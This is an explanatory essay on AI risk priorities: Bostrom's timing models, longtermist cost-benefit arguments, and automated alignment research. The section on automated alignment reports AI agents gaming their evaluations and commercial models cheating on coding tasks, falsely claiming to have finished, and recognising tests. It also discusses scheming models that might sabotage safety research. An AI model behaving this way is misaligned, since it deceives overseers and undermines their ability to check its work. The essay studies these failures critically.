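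Many people also don't yet believe that AI could kill them. MacAskill and Trammell expect spending to rise as the evidence becomes clearer, which is most likely for dangers that leaders can easily understand.

### When would people alive now accept the danger?

Selfish people and longtermists can agree that AI safety deserves more money and still disagree about when to build superintelligence. Superintelligence might kill everyone, but it might also save people who would otherwise die of cancer or old age.

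In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom examines this choice from a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, everyone then has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and lives about 1,400 more years on average. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a chance x of failure, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, which is greater than 40 as long as x is below 97.1%. If success gave them only 60 more years, the limit would fall to 33.3%.

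People could also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, about 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting, while research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk, say 10% a year. When the risk is 50%, another year of research removes five percentage points, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. When the risk is 15%, another year removes only 1.5 points. That is less than the loss from waiting, which is about 2.1 points because 2.5% of people die first and 85% of them would have survived a launch. The two effects balance when the risk is about 19%.

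The table gives some of the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last row, calculated from Bostrom's formula, shows how much risk remains at the end of a delay.

| Risk of launching now | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | Research removes 10% a year | Research removes 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
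| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |
| Risk that remains after a delay | 69% | 19% | 3.4% |

When research is slow, people should often not wait at all, because too many of them would die before the system became much safer. Discounting the future favors a longer wait. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the best delay for a 50% risk and 1% progress rises from zero to 29 years, because centuries of extra life count for less.

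Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. In his more detailed models, the best course is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before fully deploying it. He says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself and warns that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries.

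### Is longer life worth the gamble?

The risk people should accept from AI depends heavily on the benefits they expect. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers an AI that would greatly increase economic growth but might kill everyone. If each doubling of income is equally valuable, people should accept a risk of up to 33%. If extra income loses its value faster than that, the limit drops to 2% or less, because a rich person gains little from another television. But if AI also halved death rates, the limit in the second case would rise to about 25%. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on AI extending people's lives, which it might not do.

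This doesn't contradict Jones's case for spending trillions on safety, which assumes AI is coming anyway. Someone who would accept a 25% risk in return for a longer life would still pay a lot to reduce it to 20%.

People alive now also have different interests. If AI would add 20 years to everyone's life, someone with five years left would gain from launching it at any risk below 80%, while someone with sixty years left would gain only if the risk were below 25%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. AI developers might accept even more risk, since success could also bring them profit and glory.

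People's opinions don't have to follow these interests. Grandparents may prefer to wait for the sake of their grandchildren. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead*, criticises Bostrom's paper for favouring faster AI development, a position he calls "abhorrent."

Bostrom's basic model also omits futures worse than death. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that powerful people might align AI with themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Longer lives would make that worse. Suppose the launch carries no risk of extinction but might give people 1,400 years that are each as bad as an ordinary year is good. A 49% chance of this would be enough to make launching worse than not launching.

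Other readers pointed out that people care about more than how long they live. Many want their children to be happy and humanity to survive, and governments plan hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations. He also said that, all things considered, he would not endorse the person-affecting view. Even people who care too little about the far future to be longtermists may care enough to reject a 19% chance of ending humanity.

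### How long would a longtermist wait?

A longtermist could accept a far longer delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. Suppose humanity has a billion equally good years ahead, and a failed launch would destroy all of them. Waiting one year gives up a billionth of the future's value, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion.

If the risk starts at 20% and research removes 10% of what remains each year, people who count only their own lives should wait eight months, while longtermists should wait about 160 years. By then, the risk would be about one in a hundred million.

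This calculation assumes that nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. If other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, had a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, and a successful launch would remove them, the longtermist's best delay would fall to about 29 years. At the present rate, about 1.8 billion people would die of ordinary causes during that time, and superintelligence might have saved many of them.

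A pause could also create lasting dangers. Bostrom warns that enforcing one might require a powerful system of control and push the world towards totalitarianism, and that a temporary pause might become a permanent ban. A longtermist has good reason to fear both outcomes, so one who would in theory wait 29 years might prefer a shorter pause.

Medical progress could bring the two sides closer. If ordinary research slowed ageing, fewer people would die while waiting for safer AI. Bostrom agreed in his replies to readers that the best delay for existing people would then be longer.

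### What would hardly anyone alive pay for?

Some work could greatly improve the far future without helping anyone alive today. An extreme example from MacAskill and Trammell is trying to ensure that if misaligned AI kills everyone, it goes on to produce a somewhat better future.

People alive now gain almost as little from deciding how to use distant resources. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so even someone who lived for 1,400 years would never receive anything from it. MacAskill and Trammell think this lack of interest could help, because sensible proposals might meet little opposition. But opposition could grow as the resources come within reach. Companies already have a stake in who may mine asteroids, and the rules for asteroids could influence later rules for other star systems.

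AI rights could leave people alive now worse off. Suppose a company runs conscious AI workers all day, and a new law lets them spend half their time as they like. The company needs twice as much computing power to do the same work, so its customers pay more or its shareholders earn less. MacAskill and Trammell think people might oppose such rights out of self-interest, even if granting them was right in the long term. Rights might sometimes help humans too, if well-treated AI systems have less reason to seize power. But that would give people a reason to protect only the systems that could threaten them.

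Shulman and Thornley give refuges as an example of a "pure longtermist good," meaning something that improves humanity's long-term prospects but does little for the present generation. Suppose a refuge costs $1 billion and would save 1,000 people in a catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening. It saves ten expected lives, worth $100 million, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. If those 1,000 people would make the difference between recovery and extinction, a longtermist would think the refuge well worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund such projects only as far as present citizens are willing to pay for them, though longtermists can try to persuade citizens to pay more.

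### Is longtermism needed to care about AI risk?

In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander and the AI researcher Neel Nanda each argued that people don't need to be longtermists to care about AI risk, since an AI catastrophe could kill them and everyone they know. Their argument holds for mass death and for a takeover that kills everyone. Even a 1% risk of death would be a major public safety problem by the standards governments already use. The argument also holds for a takeover with survivors, because nobody could be sure of surviving or being treated well afterwards.

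Most people also have a selfish reason to worry about power concentration. Citizens of a free country can oppose dictatorship for their own sake, without a theory about future generations. But self-interest is less reliable at preventing this outcome, because the few people who might gain from it could control the army or the most capable AI.

Who gains from preventing gradual disempowerment depends more on timing. Someone who expects to lose a job and political influence within ten years has an obvious reason to act, but an 80-year-old might enjoy the early prosperity and die before the losses begin.

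The claim fails for a human-led future of low value, at least where the people alive now would enjoy that future. They might still object out of concern for digital minds or future generations, but that would be a moral view that goes beyond their own interests. It need not be longtermism, since someone could oppose the mistreatment of digital minds next year without believing that the far future matters most.

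Even when self-interest gives people a reason to act, their priorities may differ from those of longtermists. A pandemic that kills 99% of humanity is almost as bad as one that kills everyone if you count only people alive now, but to a longtermist extinction could be far worse, because the surviving 1% might rebuild.

Shulman and Thornley nevertheless claim that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. That is plausible if most of the risk comes from disasters that would kill the voters, but much less so if, as MacAskill argues, most of the future's value is at stake in choices that would leave them safe and prosperous.

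## Which problems can be solved now, and which can be left to later AI?

People willing to pay to prevent a catastrophe still need a fix that works. Their chances of success depend on whether they can check that the fix has worked, whether one company or government can apply it alone, whether it needs political agreement, and whether work done now will still matter once AI is far more capable.

A chatbot that flatters its users is easy to fix, because its developer can measure the flattery, retrain the model and measure again without asking anyone's permission. Stopping a president from misusing obedient drones is much harder. It probably takes a law, which the president may oppose, and nobody can test whether the law works before a real coup attempt.

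### How well can AI fix known faults?

Alignment has the best evidence of progress, because developers can measure many of the ways today's models misbehave. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find the fixes themselves. The study, done largely at Anthropic, used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards.

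For each fault, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any results, and had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the model. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests, and the agents could study one another's scores and improve on the best methods. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

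A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't get a high overall score by improving results only on the easy tests.

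The agents reduced all ten faults, and for each one their best method also beat the original model on a further test they had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in almost every comparison, to simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. Variety in the tests mattered, because agents that optimised for just one test did not find methods that worked more widely.

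Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each designing a method. The researchers covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents beat the researchers' best idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was unequal because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

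In the test closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, that model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5's training used only about 2,400 examples. Both scores cover just the ten faults, so they don't show that this training made the model nearly as safe overall.

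### What the tests leave out

A method can also reduce a fault without removing it. In separate runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap. If a model gave in to users in 40% of test cases, closing a quarter of the gap would still leave 30%. That failure rate might be acceptable for flattery, but not for a system that could seize power if it misbehaved once.

Chen and colleagues also found cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Usually an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but some agents built training data that imitated the tests or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring itself.

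Chen and colleagues did not check whether their fixes still work after much more training on other tasks. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment on them would take far longer than 30 minutes. Researchers also have no tests for faults that nobody has thought of.

Larger commercial models still misbehave in ways their developers want to prevent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) cites company figures for coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on them 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The break-ins and the shelved release of 2026 are further signs that alignment training doesn't reliably keep agents within their instructions.

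Bowkis and colleagues note that such misbehaviour is often easy to catch now, because models write down what they intend or deceive people clumsily. It may become harder to catch if more models learn to recognise tests, as GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have done.

### Research that people can score and research they can't

Success at reducing known faults may be weak evidence about the rest of alignment. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a measurement has improved, as Chen and colleagues did. In normal science, they have to interpret results and judge which experiments are interesting, but new data or mathematical proof can show they were wrong. In conceptual research, they can only think about the work and argue over it. Philosophy and long-range forecasting are his main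 examples.

Carlsmith wouldn't count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a great conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Alignment researchers do conceptual work when they look for dangers that no existing system poses, or decide whether test results show that a new system is safe to release. Humans have been much worse at settling such questions than scientific ones.

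Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic, because he thinks experiments can improve how people judge conceptual work. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could ask an AI to forecast events that happened after its training data ends. They could also have physicists who don't know string theory use an AI to reproduce recent results in that field, provided the AI had not seen those results. He suspects that such work, without major conceptual advances, could produce an AI as good at alignment research as the best humans. That AI could then help with the conceptual work.

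Carlsmith's plan could fail if AI systems scheme, meaning that they strategically pursue a hidden goal. Such systems might sabotage the research or hold back their best ideas. Companies might also give the research too little time or computing power. Carlsmith takes some comfort in expecting businesses to pay for better ways to evaluate AI's work, since they need to do this in fields such as biology and product design. One reader of his essay was less reassured, because companies can ultimately judge whether AI has become more capable by how much money it makes, and they can try again after a failure. People have to judge alignment with their own fallible reasoning, and a bad enough failure might be final. Work on making AI more powerful could therefore be easier to automate than work on making it safe, however hard people try to automate both.

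### Why good evidence could add up to a bad conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could mislead people even if no AI schemes. The usual plan is for each generation of AI to help researchers study the next, until AI does most of the work. At every step, somebody has to combine the evidence to estimate how likely the new model is to be scheming.

Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and ten papers each report a test for it. An honest model always passes, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the probability that it is scheming should fall to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten papers share a false assumption that would let any model pass, the probability should fall only to about 9%, roughly ninety times as high, even though every paper reported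 its results correctly.

Human researchers make this mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect it to be harder to notice when AI does the research. Copies of one model have the same blind spots. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI systems also make mistakes that wouldn't occur to a person. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py," which would let the model being tested recognize the test. And AI can write papers much faster than people can read them.

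Science usually recovers from such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory persuaded them otherwise. With a powerful AI, researchers might discover the error only by releasing the system. Bowkis and colleagues support this claim mostly with argument, and nobody knows how often automated research would go wrong in this way. But because it could, even real reductions in many faults cannot by themselves establish that a superhuman system is safe.

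### What could people do about the other problems?

Companies can do much less by themselves about power concentration, gradual disempowerment and moral error. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, proposes measures for a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. The case for these measures rests almost entirely on argument, because no country has yet faced the situations they are meant for.

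Developers could guard against power concentration by writing limits on an AI's behaviour into its model spec. MacAskill and Moorhouse want AI systems to refuse to help with extreme grabs for power, even legal ones. The details of such limits are difficult to work out. For example, if an AI is told to obey both the US Constitution and the president, developers must decide how certain it should be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses.

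Developers could test such refusals now by giving a model thousands of invented orders. Chen and colleagues made models more resistant to jailbreaks, which suggests that training could strengthen the refusals. But if 30 minutes of training can noticeably change how a small model behaves, as the same study suggests, a ruler who controlled a model could probably train its refusals away. The refusals would therefore need outside protection, such as inspections by people the ruler couldn't dismiss. Testing a model can't show whether those people would stay independent.

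AI researchers could also threaten to leave. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a "union of concerned computer scientists," whose members would refuse to work for any company or government that crossed certain lines. The threat could be powerful while companies depend on a small number of experts, but it would be nearly useless once AI could replace them.

Gradual disempowerment is harder to measure. Proposed remedies include a guaranteed income, a law that humans must own every company, and agreements between countries not to remove people from important decisions. Plenty of evidence shows that governments can redistribute money, but nearly all of it comes from governments that need workers and taxpayers. It doesn't show that they would keep doing so after AI replaced both. Officials could track the share of national income that goes to workers, but this wouldn't show whether voters still had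 any real influence.

More modest steps might help governments keep up. Civil servants who do sensitive work in the United States and Britain can't easily use the most capable AI models, while companies that lobby them can. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend changing the rules and training staff before the gap grows. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger for emergency planning, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine learning researchers, because each advance may otherwise look too small to justify a response. A trigger makes the danger easier to notice, but governments might still fail to act on it.

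Measures against moral error mostly aim to protect potential victims and keep options open. One proposal would require that any conscious digital mind be able to say what it wants, refuse tasks for good reasons and ask to leave its situation. Another would temporarily ban claiming resources in space. AI advisers could also encourage people to question their beliefs instead of flattering them. Developers can test for flattery, but they have no agreed way to test whether an adviser's moral views are right. Rights for digital minds could also help AI systems gain power over humans.

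Alignment doesn't remove this difficulty and might make it worse. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, an AI built to follow human preferences might be as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one. An AI that served most people's preferences two thousand years ago would have defended slavery.

The table compares the problems on likelihood, self-correction, solvability and who benefits. Its entries are judgements. The first row treats misuse separately because a developer's safeguards apply only to its own models.

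| Problem | Can people check success? | Can one actor apply the fix alone? | Does it need political agreement? | Will early work stay relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of AI | Partly, by attacking a model's safeguards | Only for its own models | Yes, if other developers release unsafe models | Partly, since attackers adapt |
| AI takeover | Yes for known faults, but not for a system that can fool its examiners | Each developer can align its own systems | Yes, if a careless rival could still build a dangerous one | Methods of evaluation may last longer than fixes for particular models |
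| Power concentration | Partly, since models' refusals are testable but institutions' resistance is not | No, because a ruler could override a developer | Yes, mostly within each country | Yes, if it comes before anyone can block it |
| Gradual disempowerment | Hardly, until people have lost influence | No, because competitors would gain | Yes, probably between countries as well | Yes, if the new institutions last |
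| Moral error | No, because people disagree about what success is | A developer can improve its own AI advisers | Yes, for digital minds and space | Keeping options open should, but today's answers may look crude later |

### The case for waiting

Someone could accept all this and still think researchers should work only on alignment for now. If superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and the other problems will hardly matter. If it is aligned, it can help solve them far better than people can today. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this is often good reasoning. If AI will soon transform the search for new medicines, for example, a scientist searching by hand can make a difference only in the few years before then.

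The argument for leaving a problem to later AI is weaker if the problem could become permanent before that AI arrives. Suppose people working today have a 10% chance of solving a problem, and a later AI would have an 80% chance of solving it if they failed. If the AI is certain to arrive in time, today's work raises the overall chance of success from 80% to 82%. If there is a 50% chance that the AI arrives too late, the work raises the chance from 40% to 46%, three times the gain. If the AI is certain to arrive too late, the work raises the chance from 0% to 10%.

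Power concentration is the clearest case of a problem that could arrive early. A group of humans who already have money, soldiers or an AI company could use moderately capable AI to take control of a country before superintelligence exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a coup could come before an AI takeover, because seizing power should be easier for AI with powerful humans on its side. If the coup succeeded, the plotters would control any later superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore democracy.

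### Opportunities that may not last

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. Suppose the United States and China each think they have a 50% chance of building it first and controlling everything. Each might prefer a guarantee of half the world's resources to a coin toss for all of them, because the first half is worth more to it than the second. They could therefore promise in advance to share. Once one is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to make that promise.

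MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same reasoning to politics within a country. Almost every American might now support rules to stop one person from taking over the government. Later, the people most likely to gain from breaking those rules will know who they are and will oppose the rules. Even if people agree early, the winner might ignore the agreement, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making such promises credible would be very difficult.

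Other opportunities depend on timing. Countries are already setting rules for autonomous weapons, and those rules could affect how many armed drones they own when AI becomes powerful enough to command them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, after the last one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. A treaty can take years to negotiate even with excellent advice, because the governments still have to agree. Elected officials and company leaders also take a long time to replace, so whoever is in charge when progress accelerates may make most of the decisions.

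A society can also postpone the date by which it needs an answer. If countries agreed not to send settlers or probes beyond the solar system without wide approval, they would have more time to consult better AI before anyone claimed the stars. They could make this agreement before knowing how the stars should be divided.

Problems that people leave to later AI may still need some preparation. Researchers can collect useful data and define clear questions, and officials can learn to use AI advice before a crisis. But MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for technologies that are likely to come late, such as nanotechnology or tools for changing what people want.

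One of their suggestions conflicts with the case for a pause. They argue that faster AI progress now might make the later acceleration less sudden, because researchers would already have made many of the easy improvements. That would give institutions more time to benefit from AI advice before the biggest challenges arrived. But powerful AI would also arrive sooner, so anyone who thinks alignment needs more years of research has reason to oppose faster progress now.

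### Could a correctable AI do the philosophy?

Moral error looks like the problem best left to later AI. Philosophers have argued about many of the relevant questions for centuries. One philosopher who now works on AI safety told Wei Dai that he had seriously considered working on these questions, but chose other problems because these were so hard to settle. He hoped instead for corrigible AI, which accepts correction and doesn't impose its own views. Such an AI could set out every serious position on a question, with the objections to each and the replies to those objections, while a human philosopher can spend a lifetime on a small part of that work.

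Dai doubts that the map would be enough, because it grows so quickly. If every argument prompts three replies, the tenth round alone contains 59,049 arguments (3<sup>10</sup>). Somebody has to decide which ones are worth following, and philosophers who have read the same arguments often reach different conclusions. Humans who couldn't keep up would be tempted to let the AI decide. Faster technological progress would add to that temptation by raising new moral questions that needed quick answers.

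He therefore thinks it would be extremely risky to make the transition to advanced AI without either understanding how good philosophical reasoning works or building AI that can reach correct conclusions by itself. In *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, he describes AI's competence at philosophy as a neglected problem that most decision-makers still can't see. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, also argues that AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them.

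There are reasons to expect AI to become good at philosophy. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* points out that philosophy needs no laboratory, so AI could do it quickly. Humans also know some things about philosophy, and AI could presumably copy whatever makes that possible. Improved versions of today's models might then make competent philosophical decisions, even if they left many questions open. Carlsmith already considers the best models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

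A commenter on Dai's list wondered whether anyone could improve AI's philosophical ability separately from its other abilities. Philosophy requires precise reasoning and noticing when one is confused, and both would help an AI with almost everything else. If so, philosophical skill might come automatically as AI improves, but researchers would struggle to develop it before the other abilities.

Measuring that skill is the main obstacle. Mathematicians can usually find the faulty step in a wrong proof, but a bad moral argument can persuade people for generations. Developers who train an AI on human approval may get arguments that people like rather than correct ones, a problem Bowkis and colleagues describe in safety research. Carlsmith's proposed experiment with planted mistakes would help only with mistakes that the experimenters could recognise.

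### Who would do the correcting?

An AI that accepts correction also needs somebody to correct it. A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* who favoured leaving the philosophy until later admitted that this was a serious drawback. If human morality comes largely from competition for status, as Dai fears, the public might pressure whoever controlled the AI to replace good moral answers with popular but bad ones.

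The commenter suggested searching the world for people with philosophical talent and letting them work in isolation from public opinion. To keep them honest, twenty separate groups could study the questions, and the conclusions of one group, chosen at random, would be put into practice after 30 years. Another participant replied that the scheme was open to corruption and would be unpopular. It would also move the alignment problem from the AI to the people in charge of it, whose values might be no better.

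The difficulty is greatest when one person does the correcting. A dictator's AI could be perfectly corrigible, and the dictator could use that to remove any moral view he disliked. Spreading control among many people would reduce this danger, but they would need a way to settle their disagreements. Even well-meaning users may not remain independent judges, because an AI that is unsure what they want has to keep asking them, and the way it asks could gradually change what they believe.

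In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai lists several ways in which humanity might still get these questions right. People could stop technological progress after building AI but before settling space, then spend thousands or millions of years thinking. Or they could build AI that accepts correction from its users, some of whom might care about philosophy. The second option depends on users wanting to know the answer. Voters who benefit from cheap digital labour may never ask their AI advisers whether those workers have rights, and an adviser that only carries out its users' wishes might never raise the question.

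## How should longtermists divide their effort?

Developers can test alignment more easily than anyone can test a law against coups, but that alone doesn't mean longtermists should put every dollar into alignment. A problem that is hard to solve can still deserve the next dollar if enough is at stake and few people work on it. MacAskill and Trammell compare problems this way in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures*. Their model is simple enough to work through by hand, though nearly all its inputs are guesses.

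### Surviving times Flourishing

In the model, the value of a future is the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. Total extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. Since the model is for longtermists, MacAskill and Trammell leave out everything that happens before 2100.

Surviving, or S, is the chance of reaching 2100 without a near-total loss, meaning an event that practically guarantees a future worth less than 0.1% of the best feasible one. Flourishing, or F, is the expected value of the future if no such event occurs. The expected value of the future is then:

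S × F + (1 − S) × (the value of a future after a near-total loss)

The last value is close to zero, so the total is roughly S × F. Humanity would also have to survive later centuries, but MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody today can change the chance of that. That chance therefore multiplies the value of every option equally and doesn't affect which is best.

If S is 80% and F is 10%, which is close to what MacAskill believes, the expected value is 8% of the best feasible future. Raising S by one percentage point increases this to 8.1% (81% × 10%), while raising F by one point increases it to 8.8% (80% × 11%), so a point of F adds eight times as much as a point of S.

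MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal percentage cuts in each factor's shortfall from 100%. S falls short by 20 points. Cutting that shortfall by 1% raises S to 80.2%, which adds 0.02 points to the expected value. F falls short by 90 points. Cutting that shortfall by 1% raises F to 10.9%, which adds 0.72 points, or 36 times as much.

Even eliminating the risk of a near-total loss would add only 2 points, because the future would still be worth just 10% of what it could be. MacAskill points out that raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good.

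### How much do the guesses matter?

The table repeats the calculation for other values of S and F. The first four rows use MacAskill and Trammell's figures, and the last two use figures they would probably reject.

| S | F | How many points of S is one point of F worth? | How much more does a 1% cut in F's shortfall add than a 1% cut in S's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 times |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 times |
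| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 times |
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 90% | 0.9 | 0.4 times |
| 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 times |

MacAskill and Trammell regard anything from 1.9 to 9,801 as reasonable and settle on roughly 100. The top of that range is more than 5,000 times the bottom, so MacAskill thinks better estimates of S and F would be very valuable.

By either measure, Flourishing has the greater scale whenever F is lower than S. Someone who thinks most futures with human survivors would be nearly as good as possible, as in the fifth row, should care more about Surviving. So should someone who expects an AI takeover to destroy nearly all value, as in the last row.

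MacAskill has discussed a case like the last row, in which AI takeover has a 90% chance of ruining the future and other problems would halve the future's value even without a takeover. The expected value is 5%. Halving the risk of takeover would raise it to 27.5%, while halving the loss from everything else would raise it only to 7.5%. Doing both would raise it to about 41%. Eliminating the takeover risk would raise it to 50%, but MacAskill thinks that halving both would probably be easier.

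The model also assumes that F is positive. If the average surviving future contained more suffering than happiness, raising S would lower the expected value. Some longtermists take this possibility seriously because of how humans treat farmed animals and might one day treat digital minds. They can still favour work on Flourishing, since raising F is worthwhile even if F is negative.

### Fewer workers and harder problems

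MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving, after adjusting for the quality of the money and labour each receives. Most people would pay a lot to avoid being killed, but hardly anyone would pay to improve the use of distant galaxies. Parts of a well-known problem can also be neglected. Many people worry about autocracy, for example, but very few work on preventing coups by people with AI armies.

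Neglectedness matters because early work usually achieves more than later work. If each doubling of spending buys the same amount of progress, an extra dollar achieves ten times as much in a field with a tenth of the funding.

They also guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, so they expect these two considerations roughly to cancel out. With a scale about 100 times greater, work on Flourishing would then be about 100 times more valuable per dollar. They conclude only that it is "at least in the same ballpark" as work on Surviving. This caution makes sense, because combining the extremes of their ranges puts the value of work on Flourishing anywhere from a fifth to 98,000 times that of work on Surviving.

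### How low tractability can reverse the ranking

Suppose a foundation has $10 million to give. The world spends $1 billion on Surviving and $100 million on Flourishing, so the gift would increase spending by 1% on Surviving or by 10% on Flourishing. Assume that spending 10% more on Surviving would cut its shortfall by 1%, and that spending 1% more would cut it by 0.1%.

If S is 80% and F is 10%, giving to Surviving raises S from 80% to 80.02%, which adds 0.002 points to the expected value. If Flourishing were equally tractable, the same gift to Flourishing would cut its shortfall by 1% and add 0.72 points, or 360 times as much. If Flourishing were only a thousandth as tractable, the gift would add 0.00072 points, so the foundation should choose Surviving.

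| How tractable is Flourishing compared with Surviving? | Value of giving to Flourishing relative to Surviving, if S is 80% and F is 10% | The same, if S is 65% and F is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Equally tractable | 360 times | 19 times |
| A tenth as tractable | 36 times | 1.9 times |
| A hundredth | 3.6 times | 0.19 times |
| A thousandth | 0.36 times | 0.02 times |

In the last column, the ranking reverses once Flourishing is a hundredth as tractable, which is within MacAskill and Trammell's own range. Two longtermists could therefore both accept the model, use tractability estimates from that range, and still give the $10 million to different causes.

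Doubts about whether the effects last have the same result as lower tractability. In the third row, when S is 80%, Flourishing is worth 3.6 times as much as survival. If an improvement to the future has only a 5% chance of lasting, while survival certainly lasts, the 3.6 falls to 0.18.

But the benefit of preventing extinction may not last either. In a comment on Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Ben Millwood points out that preventing an extinction only delays it unless the risk later becomes very low. People who expect the risk to fall that far usually think humanity will be safe once it has spread through space. If so, he argues, space settlement might also preserve our ideas and institutions, for better or worse.

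### Can anyone improve the far future on purpose?

David Manheim doubts that work on Flourishing is tractable at all. He wrote a post titled "...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?" for *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. In a comment during the debate, he said there might be something meaningful to discuss if people "had any way of tractably doing anything with future AI systems."

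This objection also applies to alignment, which tries to influence systems that don't exist yet. MacAskill and Trammell reply that alignment researchers made progress by working on "baby" versions of their problem in existing models. They suggest doing the same for Flourishing. For example, developers can study which values to give today's AI, and governments can settle who may mine asteroids before anyone can claim a star.

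The comparison is imperfect because an alignment researcher can train a model and measure whether it lies less often, but nobody can measure whether a rule about asteroids has improved how galaxies are used. A forum user asked for examples of work from 20 years ago that was meant to shape the long-term future and still mattered. Early alignment research would be one, but it was mostly aimed at Surviving.

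MacAskill and Trammell are most encouraged by how much the prospects for AI safety have changed. About a decade earlier, people worried about AI takeover had almost nowhere to work or donate except MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Dozens of organisations now work on the problem. MacAskill and Trammell had doubted that the field was tractable, and they admit that they were wrong. The field's growth shows that a neglected area can become able to use money and talent. It is weaker evidence that the work has reduced the danger, which still depends on systems nobody has built.

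A worthwhile problem can also only be so intractable. Suppose doubling the effort on a typical problem makes 10% progress. If another problem is a tenth as tractable, a doubling makes 1% progress, so reaching 10% takes about ten doublings, or roughly 1,000 times the resources. If it is a hundredth as tractable, reaching 10% takes about a hundred doublings, which would require more money than exists. MacAskill and Trammell think problems that seem at all tractable rarely differ in tractability by more than a factor of 100 or so. They add that Flourishing includes many separate problems, so it would be surprising if all of them were hopeless.

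Lack of time may be a bigger obstacle. AI safety took many years to become a useful field, and superintelligence could arrive before research on Flourishing has had as long to develop. MacAskill and Trammell think this research looks comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away.

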